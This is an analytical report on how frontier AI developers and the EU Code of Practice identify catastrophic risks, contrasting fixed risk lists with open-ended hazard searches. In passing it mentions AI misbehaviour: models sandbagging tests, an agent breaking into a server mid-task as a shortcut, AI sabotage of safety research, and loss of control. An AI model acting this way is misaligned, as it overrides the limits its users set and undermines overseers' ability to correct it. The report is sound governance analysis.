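# Fixed risk lists and open-ended hazard identification in AI risk management

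## What it means to identify a hazard, and two ways of doing it

Hazard identification is the part of risk management that involves looking for the ways a system could cause harm, before estimating how likely or severe that harm would be. Engineers in aviation, chemical processing and other industries where a failure can kill people treat it as a separate task with its own methods. By contrast, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models ("frontier" models) mostly name a few dangers in advance and test each new model against that list. The list usually includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by the model itself.

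A company publishes its list of risks in its safety framework, the policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its most advanced models. For each listed risk, the company typically sets a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which stated safeguards are required.

Whether a fixed list of risks can replace a search for hazards depends on a few terms that standards bodies have defined with some care, and on a few distinctions that people arguing about AI risk often overlook.

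### The vocabulary

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines the basic safety terms. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

Chlorine stored in a tank at a waterworks is a hazard, even when none is leaking. A valve cracking and letting gas out is an event, and the poisoning of workers is the consequence. The risk depends on how bad the poisoning would be and how probable it is. That probability depends on whether anyone works near the tank, how likely the valve is to crack, and whether the people nearby can get away in time.

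ISO's general vocabulary for risk management, available in an identical edition as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines the related terms. An event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, and it can also be something expected that fails to happen. A consequence is the outcome of an event, and it can grow through knock-on effects. "Risk source" is a broader term than hazard and covers any element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives high voltage and disease-causing organisms as examples of hazards. It lists unclear authority over decisions, poor data and a badly specified objective for the system as other risk sources, which are harmless in themselves.

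The general standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes good outcomes as well as bad ones, while the safety guide defines it more narrowly as the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues take the overall structure of their survey from the general standards but rely on the safety guide for content, because their subject is harm to people. The narrower definition is more useful for AI hazards for the same reason.

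Risk identification is the process of finding, recognising and describing risks. It covers the sources of risk, events, their causes and their possible consequences, and can draw on historical data, theoretical analysis, expert opinion and the needs of those affected. Finding, recognising and describing are separate activities, so a company can describe the risks on its list in detail, with expert help, without ever finding a new one.

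AI developers use the term threat model, or risk model, for a described chain of events that leads from a model's ability or behaviour to a harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likens this to the hazardous event in the safety guide. The comparison is imperfect, because the paper counts CBRN capability as a hazardous event, while an ability that nobody has yet used looks more like the chlorine in the tank. The difference matters somewhat in practice, since one ability can start many chains of events, and someone who has named the ability may have thought about only one of them.

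### Why a miss at this step is costly

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into five stages. An organisation first sets the scope of the exercise and decides how much risk it will accept (planning). It then identifies risks (identification), estimates the likelihood and severity of each (analysis), compares those estimates with the criteria set during planning (evaluation), and reduces any unacceptable risks to an acceptable level (mitigation). In the NSW Government's *Chapter 5*, part of an Australian risk guide for public agencies, the question for identification is "What can happen and why?" Questions about how likely a risk is and whether it is tolerable come later.

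If nobody identifies a risk, nobody estimates it, compares it with a limit, or designs a safeguard for it. The ISO vocabulary notes that residual risk, the risk left over after treatment, can contain unidentified risk. The ISO/IEC safety guide explains that "safe" means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, although people often take it to mean protected from all hazards. A declaration that a model is safe therefore covers only the hazards that somebody recognised, and an outsider needs to know how those hazards were identified.

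Most of what the public hears about as AI safety testing therefore comes after hazard identification. When a developer measures whether a model can help a novice with a pathogen, it is analyzing a risk that was identified earlier, when someone decided that pathogens were worth testing for and something else was not. Ziosi and colleagues also classify these capability tests as risk analysis, and add that they measure what a model can do, which is not by itself the risk it poses.

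A risk that is missed at first may still be managed, either because it comes to light later or because a safeguard against another risk happens to reduce it. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the organisation's general guideline, describes the process as iterative in practice, with monitoring throughout, so an overlooked risk may be found later, though possibly only through an accident. Limits on who can use a model, introduced to address one danger, may well reduce another that nobody had in mind, though nobody would then know by how much. However, both ISO documents warn that risk treatment can itself introduce new risks, which is a reason to repeat the search after every round of safeguards. ISO/IEC also caution that the absence of past incidents does not necessarily imply a low risk.

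A risk can also be left out before identification starts. ISO expects an organisation to consider specific inclusions and exclusions when it defines its scope, so a company can decide to assess only CBRN weapons and cyberattack without necessarily departing from standard practice. It may have considered other risks and excluded them, or it may never have thought of them, and an outsider can't tell which. ISO also expects the exclusions behind a risk analysis to be documented and explained to decision-makers, which a company can do only for exclusions it knows it has made.

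### Fixed outcomes, fixed questions

Assessors using a fixed risk list decide on the harms in advance and ask whether the model could cause each one, while those using an open-ended method decide on the questions in advance and identify possible harms from the answers. Ziosi and colleagues draw a similar line between identifying risks from those already documented, such as in published catalogues, and identifying them in a more open-ended way, for instance by asking experts and stakeholders for their views.

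Safety engineers use both fixed lists and open-ended identification. An ISO/IEC guide describes two arrangements for a safety standard. In one, the committee that drafts the standard assesses specific, known hazards on everybody's behalf. In the other, the manufacturer assesses the hazards it identifies itself, as it would under the standards for machinery and medical devices. The guide also encourages drafters to consider attaching a list of the product's known hazards. The textbook *Process Systems Risk Management* has a section on "comparative" methods, which begin by asking what hazardous events have already occurred in the same industry, with the same or similar products and processes, and whether they could happen again in the plant being assessed. Such a list draws on experience, sometimes bitter, and it would be foolish to discard it. AI developers have much less experience to draw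 on. Ziosi and colleagues point to the limited historical experience with frontier models and to how quickly the settings in which they are used change.

The two approaches differ in degree. The chemical industry's hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a standard example of an open-ended method, yet the team works through a fixed set of prompts, called guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "less", for each part of a design. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts look for unsafe control and feedback across a whole system and the people in it, but they start from a stated set of losses, so they partly settle the outcomes in advance. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT* describes the structured what-if technique, a hybrid that combines checklists with brainstorming. Fixed lists also vary. A list can have four entries or several hundred, and a team could explore an entry such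 as "cyberattack" in an open-ended way.

How open-ended a procedure is depends largely on how general its fixed part is. Starting from "loss of life" rules out almost no way of dying, while starting from "a lone actor makes a nerve agent with the model's help" rules out nearly everything else. A workable test is whether the procedure can count as a result a harm that nobody named beforehand. An engineer who asks what happens if no cooling water arrives may find a fire, a toxic release or a spoiled batch, and all of these go into the record. A tester who measures a model's hacking ability may also notice an unrelated problem and tell a colleague, but the procedure doesn't count it as a result.

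Prompts can make a search for hazards more open. Experts given no prompts will probably name what they already worry about, in effect working from a list in their heads. A guideword is meant to push them beyond that list. Long catalogues of AI risks can help in the same way, by reducing blind spots, but Koessler and Schuett, whose earlier review Ziosi and colleagues draw on, caution that such catalogues may also give a misleading sense of completeness.

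### Cutting by severity and cutting by kind

Developers' frameworks are about catastrophes, and a common defence of their short risk lists is that a company cannot address every small harm. That is an argument for limiting the list by severity, so that only harms above a certain size count. Clymer and colleagues, in work on safety arguments for AI that Feakins and colleagues discuss, set the threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Limiting the list by category is different because it admits only certain kinds of harm, whatever their size.

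A team can apply either cut without the other. For example, it could search for anything that might kill thousands of people, by any route, and discard the rest. That would be an open-ended search with a severity cut. Moving from "only catastrophes matter" to "only these four domains matter" requires a further premise, that the four domains contain all or nearly all of the catastrophic risk. This premise may be true, but it is an empirical claim, and it is hard to see how anyone could support it without having searched outside the four domains at some point.

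The severity cut also has problems. Feakins and colleagues observe that it leaves out harms such as those from sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, which could amplify bias or do psychological damage. They also ask who sets the threshold, and whether a model's pursuit of a badly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only once the damage reaches billions of dollars, or once somebody could reasonably foresee a certain number of deaths. Part of the difficulty is that people estimate severity in the analysis stage, after they have found the hazard, and the same flaw may be trivial in one deployment and ruinous in another. A company that filters by severity at the end of a search has at least looked at the risks it discards, but if it uses a list of categories in place of that filter at the start, it discards risks without examining them.

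### Missing categories and missing pathways

A list can fail in two ways. It may lack a category. For example, a company that lists weapons, cyberattack and autonomous behaviour has no entry for a financial panic that starts when thousands of copies of one model react to the same news in the same way. Or the list may include the category, but the assessors miss a pathway inside it. Under "cyberattack", they may consider a criminal who asks the model for malicious code but overlook an AI agent with internet access that breaks into a server during an ordinary task because the break-in was the shortest way to finish.

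Anyone who reads a framework can spot a missing category, and the company can fix it by adding an entry. Missing pathways within a listed category are harder to see, because readers may assume from the heading that someone has dealt with them, and adding more categories doesn't fix them. There is some reason to think they are common. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' frameworks concentrate on what models can do and how they tend to behave, and cover deployment context and affordances (roughly, the tools, access and permissions a model has in use) less systematically. In their view, this can obscure how the real risk depends on a model's configuration or on how a customer builds it into other software. They add that most organisations do not systematically write out the ways people could misuse their systems.

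The order of steps in the ISO/IEC guide makes this sort of gap less likely. The assessor first works out who will use the product and who else it will affect, then what they will use it for, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, and only then looks for hazards at every stage from installation to disposal. The assessor therefore derives the categories of harm from the product's uses. This is straightforward for a kettle but much harder for a general-purpose model, whose uses nobody can enumerate. That difficulty is the most serious practical reason for starting from a list of harms instead.

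### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on the two approaches, and some are stronger than others. Documents from developers and regulators are the best source on what anyone has promised or required, but they show little about what staff do in private. Analyzing how each method works step by step can establish what a team could find with it, but not what a tired team on a deadline will find. Experiments that count the hazards found with different methods are better evidence of that, though results from another kind of system may not carry over to a language model. Trials on AI systems avoid that problem. Incidents prove that a pathway to harm exists better than any argument can, but they are a skewed sample. Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which may favor the events that drew the most public attention over the most probable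 or severe ones.

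## The risk lists in AI developers' safety frameworks

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, most developers' frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack and autonomous behaviour, and a minority add other domains. The current frameworks of five large developers broadly fit that description, but they differ in ways it does not cover, and one has no entry for cyberattack.

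### What the current lists contain

Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, the fourth revision since a complete rewrite in February. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* appeared the same month. Meta presented it in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) as a broader and more rigorous version of an earlier policy. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) dates from 30 June.

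OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the five and may soon be replaced. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI is rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to its highest level for hacking ability. When OpenAI classified Astra on 1 September 2026, it still pointed readers to the April 2025 version, so the table below gives that version's list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company's practices fit laws in California and the European Union, also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. But OpenAI (2026) still describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

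| Developer | Document | Risk domains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment, as one domain |
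| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 | Includes offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation |

Anthropic is the only one of the five developers without a threshold for cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks that in practice the company needs to deal with them.

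Part of this disagreement is about severity. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI's threshold is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A wave of cyberattacks on hospitals and banks could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Two companies could therefore agree about what hackers might do with a model and still publish different lists.

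The headings also don't show exactly what each entry covers. "Loss of control", "AI self-improvement" and "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" overlap but are not the same, and xAI acknowledges that its own domains may overlap. A company may also work on risks that its list omits. Anthropic, for example, points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and describes the scaling policy as one part of its approach to safety. The list determines which risks get a threshold and, with it, a set of safeguards that the company has announced in advance.

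### From a domain to a safeguard

For each risk domain on its list, the developer describes at least one risk model, sets a capability threshold, tests whether an AI model has reached it, and applies safeguards if it has. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists capability thresholds among the elements they share.

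Anthropic's risk list includes non-novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a risk model in which individuals or small groups with limited resources use an AI model to gain access to such weapons. Anthropic's policy bases a threshold on this risk model. An AI model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and deploy it.

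Evaluations then roughly measure each model's capabilities. Anthropic found high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge in Claude Opus 4.6 and noticeably weaker abilities in the older Claude Sonnet 4. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic runs software that screens conversations in real time, vets users who want an exemption, pays outsiders who find ways around the filters, and guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Sonnet 4 has fewer protections, mainly harmlessness training and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. Staff then estimated the remaining risk as "very low but not negligible".

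The risk model shapes every later step. Anthropic has a second entry for novel weapons because it assumes a different attacker there, a team with perhaps millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. An evaluation built around a novice wouldn't show whether a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The missing-pathway problem arises even in this domain, which nearly every developer lists. Neither entry has a threshold for an accident at a legitimate laboratory that followed a model's mistaken protocol, even though it would involve the same pathogens and possibly the same model.

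In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its model Astra had "critical" cyber capability. By 1 September, it had more evidence and concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. In OpenAI's assessment, a suitably equipped Astra could find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of hardened targets and turn them into working attacks without human direction. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a model that meets this threshold. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

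OpenAI publicly disclosed the possible danger from its model's hacking ability when it could no longer rule that danger out, more than three weeks before it was convinced the danger was real. A cautious threshold should work this way, but OpenAI had one only because cybersecurity was on its risk list. The same hacking ability in a Claude model would not, by itself, cross any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

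### How a risk gets onto a list

OpenAI gives the most explicit account of how it chooses. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates passes five tests:

1. Plausible: somebody can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: evaluations exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm reaches the bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
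4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available before frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can undo it.

Persuasion is a good test case because OpenAI listed it in its safety framework and later removed it. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

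Suppose a government uses a model to hold millions of private conversations that convince citizens a fair election was stolen. The path to harm is plausible, since propaganda has helped start violence before. The harm could be severe, though many steps separate a changed opinion from a death. It is harder to measure. An experimenter can record how far a conversation moves a volunteer's views, but learns little from this about whether a country will slide into unrest. The campaign may also fail the fourth test, because propagandists managed without AI, unless the lower cost and the tailoring to each listener count as a new outcome. It probably fails the fifth, because opinions shift over months and opponents have time to respond.

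So OpenAI's decision looks reasonable for this version of the risk, but weaker for the version in its first framework, which set the critical level at content able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Nothing available before frontier AI does that, and if almost anyone could be persuaded, it is hard to see who would organise the remedy. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, cites that threshold in arguing against the removal. He accepts that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but argues that OpenAI must still do its share. In effect, the tests apply to a particular risk model, so whoever writes that model has a lot of influence over the result.

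Only the third test screens purely for severity. The second and fifth partly check whether thresholds and safeguards are a suitable tool for the risk. This is sensible, since a threshold has no effect if no evaluation can detect when a model crosses it, but a risk can be just as large when nobody can measure it. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second tier, "Research Categories", for capabilities that fail the tests but might still contribute to severe harm. These include sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming in tests), autonomous replication, and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI gives these capabilities research attention but sets no thresholds for them, and it includes persuasion in neither tier.

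All five tests also only screen risks that somebody has already proposed. For the earlier step of proposing risks, OpenAI describes a "holistic" assessment that draws on its own research and signals and, where appropriate, on outside experts. This description covers who might supply ideas, but it includes no method for finding a danger that none of these people has thought of.

Anthropic weighs how large and how likely a harm could be, and its report gives a rough calculation for one entry, sabotage by AI models inside the organisations that use them. Sabotage of safety research, for example, would matter mostly by making a later catastrophe more likely. If it raised the probability of that catastrophe by half, from *p* to 1.5*p*, it would add half the catastrophe's original expected harm. That puts sabotage in the same range as the worst risks on the list. Anthropic also includes sabotage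 because working on it will give the company early experience with problems it expects to meet again.

The other developers explained their choices less in the earlier framework versions that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared. Google DeepMind attributed its choice of domains to "early research" that had judged them most likely to lead to severe harm, but the institute found no formal method behind the selection. Meta defined catastrophic outcomes, mapped the causal pathways that could produce them, and looked for scenarios sufficient to bring them about. Meta's approach is the closest of these to what a safety engineer would do and, like STPA, starts from losses. It can reveal new pathways to the outcomes a team starts with, but not additional outcomes.

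### Reviewing the list and watching for new risks

All five companies allow for adding risks to their lists. Describing a procedure for finding new risks would also require stating who looks for them, when, by what method, and what happens to the results.

Anthropic has the firmest schedule. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that states its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess and names the ones it assessed. The policy's list is a minimum, so the company can add a threat without rewriting the policy. According to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August 2026 report was 186 pages long and covered three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

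Anthropic's policy has no step for finding catastrophic risks outside its list. Version 2.1, from March 2025, committed Anthropic to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards, but the current version has no equivalent commitment. The instructions for outside reviewers also don't include looking for missing risks. Reviewers must say whether a Risk Report contains enough information "to assess the identified risks" and recommend ways of "further reducing identified risks". They may also disagree with Anthropic's key claims, so they could raise a missing risk that way.

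Anthropic does more to search for risks within its categories. For novel weapons, it promises to identify the most worrying specific pathways and share them with policymakers. In the February report, staff examined eight sabotage pathways, including hidden flaws in code, poisoned training data for future models and interference with decisions in major governments, and added a section for others. The company also plans, at its threshold for automated research, to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems analyse the logs for concerning behaviour by people or models. This monitoring could reveal something nobody had predicted, which a test for a named ability rarely does.

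Google DeepMind's commitment is less clear. In a post on its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) described assessments that include "systematic risk identification". The phrase suggests a procedure, but the Future of Life Institute could not find one behind the choice of domains. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. The same revision merged the domains for misalignment and machine-learning research, according to the independent summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The new levels are useful because they give Google DeepMind a finer scale for risks it already follows, but they do not help it find others.

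OpenAI's governance framework has sections on identifying risks and on assessing the framework itself, and its research tier works as a kind of watch list. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company has a broad suite of evaluations, but a company can run many evaluations without looking for risks it hasn't listed. Meta says it "currently focuses" on three areas, and xAI calls its domains the "principal pathways" to severe harm. Both phrases allow for other risks but don't commit either company to looking for them.

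### The case for a short list

The first reason developers give for short lists is that they concentrate effort on the most serious risks. OpenAI, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presented its revision as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Anthropic wants its policy to stay with the measures most central to the risks it ranks highest, and its record suggests that its capacity for testing is limited. It originally required a full round of evaluations every three months, and found that this pace pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness. On its page of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) also admits that some early evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. If teams struggle to test three or four domains properly, they would probably do poor work on a list of twelve.

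This is a good argument for evaluating only a few risks in depth, but a much weaker one for considering only a few. Writing down a candidate risk, discussing it for an afternoon and rejecting it takes far less work than building an evaluation for it. Someone must still sort the results of a search for risks, and a long register of remote dangers can distract people from the serious ones. But a company can't prioritize the worst harms if it has never considered some of them.

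The second argument is that with a threshold, people know what to do before the danger arrives. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, made this argument in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain ability, and to holding the model back if they are not. Karnofsky has called such abilities tripwires. People who disagree about whether a model will ever reach the ability can still agree on what should follow if it does, and the company has to put the full safeguards in place only when they are needed. The commitment also gives the company a deadline, and so a reason to start building the safeguards early, which a general duty to look for hazards does not.

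Applying these frameworks depends on being able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI was able to do this with Astra, where the ability was fairly concrete. Anthropic has had more trouble with automated research. One version of that threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that the company can plausibly attribute to automation. In its example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Applying this threshold requires measuring overall progress and deciding how much of it came from AI. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of the threshold required more subjective judgement than it would like. It has since revised the definition twice, and concedes that the threshold has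 been hard to define.

Tripwires suit harms that require a distinct ability, such as writing a working exploit, but they are much less useful for harms that arise from how people deploy a model. For example, testing a single copy of a model would not reveal the risk of a financial panic among many copies, because that risk depends on how many firms have delegated their trading to the same model. Identifying it would require examining the market as well as the model.

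The third argument is that outsiders can check a specific promise, whereas a developer could far more easily appear to keep a general promise to look for hazards. Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days late, and could acknowledge this because it had set a three-month deadline. METR could compare twelve policies because they share a structure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, credits such frameworks with laying a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

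Developers can also weaken a specific promise. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations if other developers do not. It still promises to delay in some situations, for instance if it has a significant lead over every competitor and no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) expected some people to be upset at the move away from hard commitments, and pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise them. The annual external review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were good.

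A search for hazards could also be open to inspection if the company kept a record of who took part, what questions they asked and which candidate hazards they rejected. Anthropic's rule on publishing its criteria partly allows this, since it requires the company to explain how it chooses risks but not to list the ones it considered and left out.

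## Laws and codes: named risks and the duty to search for others

Developers decide how far to look beyond their own lists of risks, but lawmakers have begun to make part of that decision for them. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies to always assess four named risks and to look for others. California and New York define the categories of harm in statute and don't require developers to look beyond them.

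### The Code's place in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act alone does not make clear what providers must do in practice. The Code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail.

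Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, while a company that doesn't sign has to show this by other means. But the Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, include a warning that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

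One of the Code's three chapters, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, deals with systemic risk. Under Commitment 2 of that chapter, signatories must follow "a structured process" to identify a model's systemic risks (Measure 2.1) and then develop scenarios for each one (Measure 2.2).

### How a signatory identifies risks

The signatory first lists risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic, working from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must also draw on a set of examples, many of which appear in none of the developers' frameworks. They include major accidents, public mental health, privacy, economic security, non-human welfare and concentration of power. These headings are so general that they exclude very little, so this part of the procedure is open-ended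 in the sense used earlier.

The signatory must consider three kinds of information when compiling the list. The first is information that isn't specific to the model, which the chapter suggests gathering through web searches, literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert panels and consultations with affected communities. The second is information about the model and similar models, including serious incidents, near misses and whatever the company has learned from monitoring its products after release. The third is information from public bodies, chiefly the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and its Scientific Panel of independent experts.

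That last source is limited by how well the public bodies themselves monitor the field. When the Code came out, the chairs who had drafted the chapter complained that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development, and recommended a foresight unit. The Scientific Panel, which has 60 members according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, may fill some of that gap.

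Next, the signatory analyses the nature and sources of each candidate. The chapter lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk:

1. It is specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market.
3. That impact can spread at scale across the value chain, from the model's provider to the businesses that build on it and their customers.

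Six further characteristics contribute but are not essential. For example, the risk may grow with the number of users, move faster than anyone can respond, set off other risks or be hard to reverse.

The chapter's non-exhaustive list of risk sources has 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies in a model's behaviour) and 13 other factors, such as access to tools, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems. It covers much of what Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks treat less systematically. A team could also use the 37 entries as prompts, asking what might go wrong because of each one, although the chapter doesn't require this.

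The signatory then decides which candidates are systemic risks of its model. There is no scoring rule. A candidate that lacks an essential characteristic presumably drops out, and the signatory judges how much weight to give the other characteristics.

Whatever this search turns up, the signatory must add four specified risks:

- **CBRN:** enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
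- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

The definitions are broader than some of the developers' entries. The word "accidents", for instance, covers laboratory accidents, which neither of Anthropic's weapons thresholds includes.

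For every identified risk, specified or not, the signatory writes scenarios in which the risk might materialise, choosing an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail. It uses them in evaluations, in risk modelling and in estimating the risk's probability and severity, then decides whether the risk is acceptable.

At that last stage, the chapter requires the signatory to define measurable tiers of model capability for the four specified risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For any other risk, the signatory may use different criteria if such tiers are unsuitable. Under the Code, a signatory cannot leave out a risk just because it lacks a measurable tier, whereas OpenAI's selection tests exclude risks that nobody can measure.

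### A market panic as a worked example

None of the four specified risks obviously covers the financial panic among thousands of copies of one model, since nobody is attacking anything and each copy may be doing just what its owner wants.

A signatory would have good reason to list this risk as a candidate, because the chapter's examples include economic security and critical sectors. To research it, staff could read studies of past crashes involving automated trading, interview market supervisors, and check how many of the company's business customers already let the model place orders. Several of the chapter's listed sources of risk apply, including tool access, the number of business users, and mis-coordination with other AI systems.

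The panic also has most of the contributing characteristics. It would grow with the model's reach, unfold within minutes and cascade from one market to another. Two of the essential characteristics are easy to establish, since a crash would hit the EU market and spread through every firm that had built on the model.

The remaining condition is that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a signatory could use it to drop the panic from its list. The danger comes from many firms relying on the same model, and an older, cheaper model used by as many firms might produce the same crash. On that view, the risk isn't systemic in the legal sense. But firms will probably hand over their trading only to a model good enough to run it unsupervised, in which case the frontier capability creates the exposure. Both readings are defensible, but the chapter's rules of interpretation favour the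 second because they direct signatories to resolve doubts about risk types in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of the harm.

Suppose the signatory keeps the risk. One scenario might begin with a false report that a large bank has defaulted. Trading agents at several hundred firms sell, prices fall, and the agents treat the falling prices as confirmation. Evaluators could run many copies of the model in a simulated market. A limit on the share of trading in any one market that passes through the model would make more sense as an acceptance criterion than a capability tier. The signatory would need usage data to apply it. The AI Office has encouraged this kind of monitoring. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the Office showed signatories how analysing real-world use can contribute to systemic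 risk assessment.

The capability requirement would probably also remove some of the chapter's own examples, such as non-consensual intimate images, which people can make with small, freely available models. EU legislators dealt with that harm directly by banning AI systems that generate such images. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

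So the Code's search can cover any kind of harm, but it is limited by where the harm comes from. This is somewhat like OpenAI's "net new" test, except that the signatory has to consider a candidate risk before rejecting it.

### What would count as an inadequate search

The chapter prescribes no hazard analysis method. Neither HAZOP nor STPA appears in the identification measures, and the glossary defines a process simply as a structured set of actions. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to evaluate models and to model and estimate risks, but Measure 2.1 sets no such standard for identifying risks. The AI Office could still argue that the standard applies to identification, because a signatory's whole safety framework must be state of the art.

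The chapter is much more exact about testing than about identifying risks. It suggests what qualifications evaluators should have, such as a relevant PhD or three years' experience, and treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. For identification, it sets no minimum for how many people a signatory involves, how much time it spends or how many candidate risks it considers.

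The drafting is also circular. The measure on background research belongs to the analysis stage, where signatories gather information relevant to a risk they have already identified. Signatories must include open-ended testing in their evaluations to find unexpected behaviours and emergent properties, but they run those evaluations separately for each identified risk. A tester exploring a model's hacking ability might find something unrelated, and the signatory would then have to take it into account the next time it compiled candidate risks. Still, the chapter doesn't require any testing that starts without a risk in mind.

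A signatory would clearly breach Measure 2.1 if it assessed only the four specified risks, with no process for finding others, or if it ignored a warning from the AI Office. It is much harder to say whether a signatory has complied if its team goes through the examples in one afternoon and rejects them all as not specific to high-impact capabilities, because the team would have followed a structured process and reached a defensible conclusion.

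There are reasons not to prescribe a method for identifying risks. No method has an established record on frontier models, and a prescribed one could become a form-filling exercise or go out of date. The chapter also encourages companies to improve on existing practice, which is harder if the law fixes the technique. But the drafters could still have required a record of the candidate risks that companies rejected.

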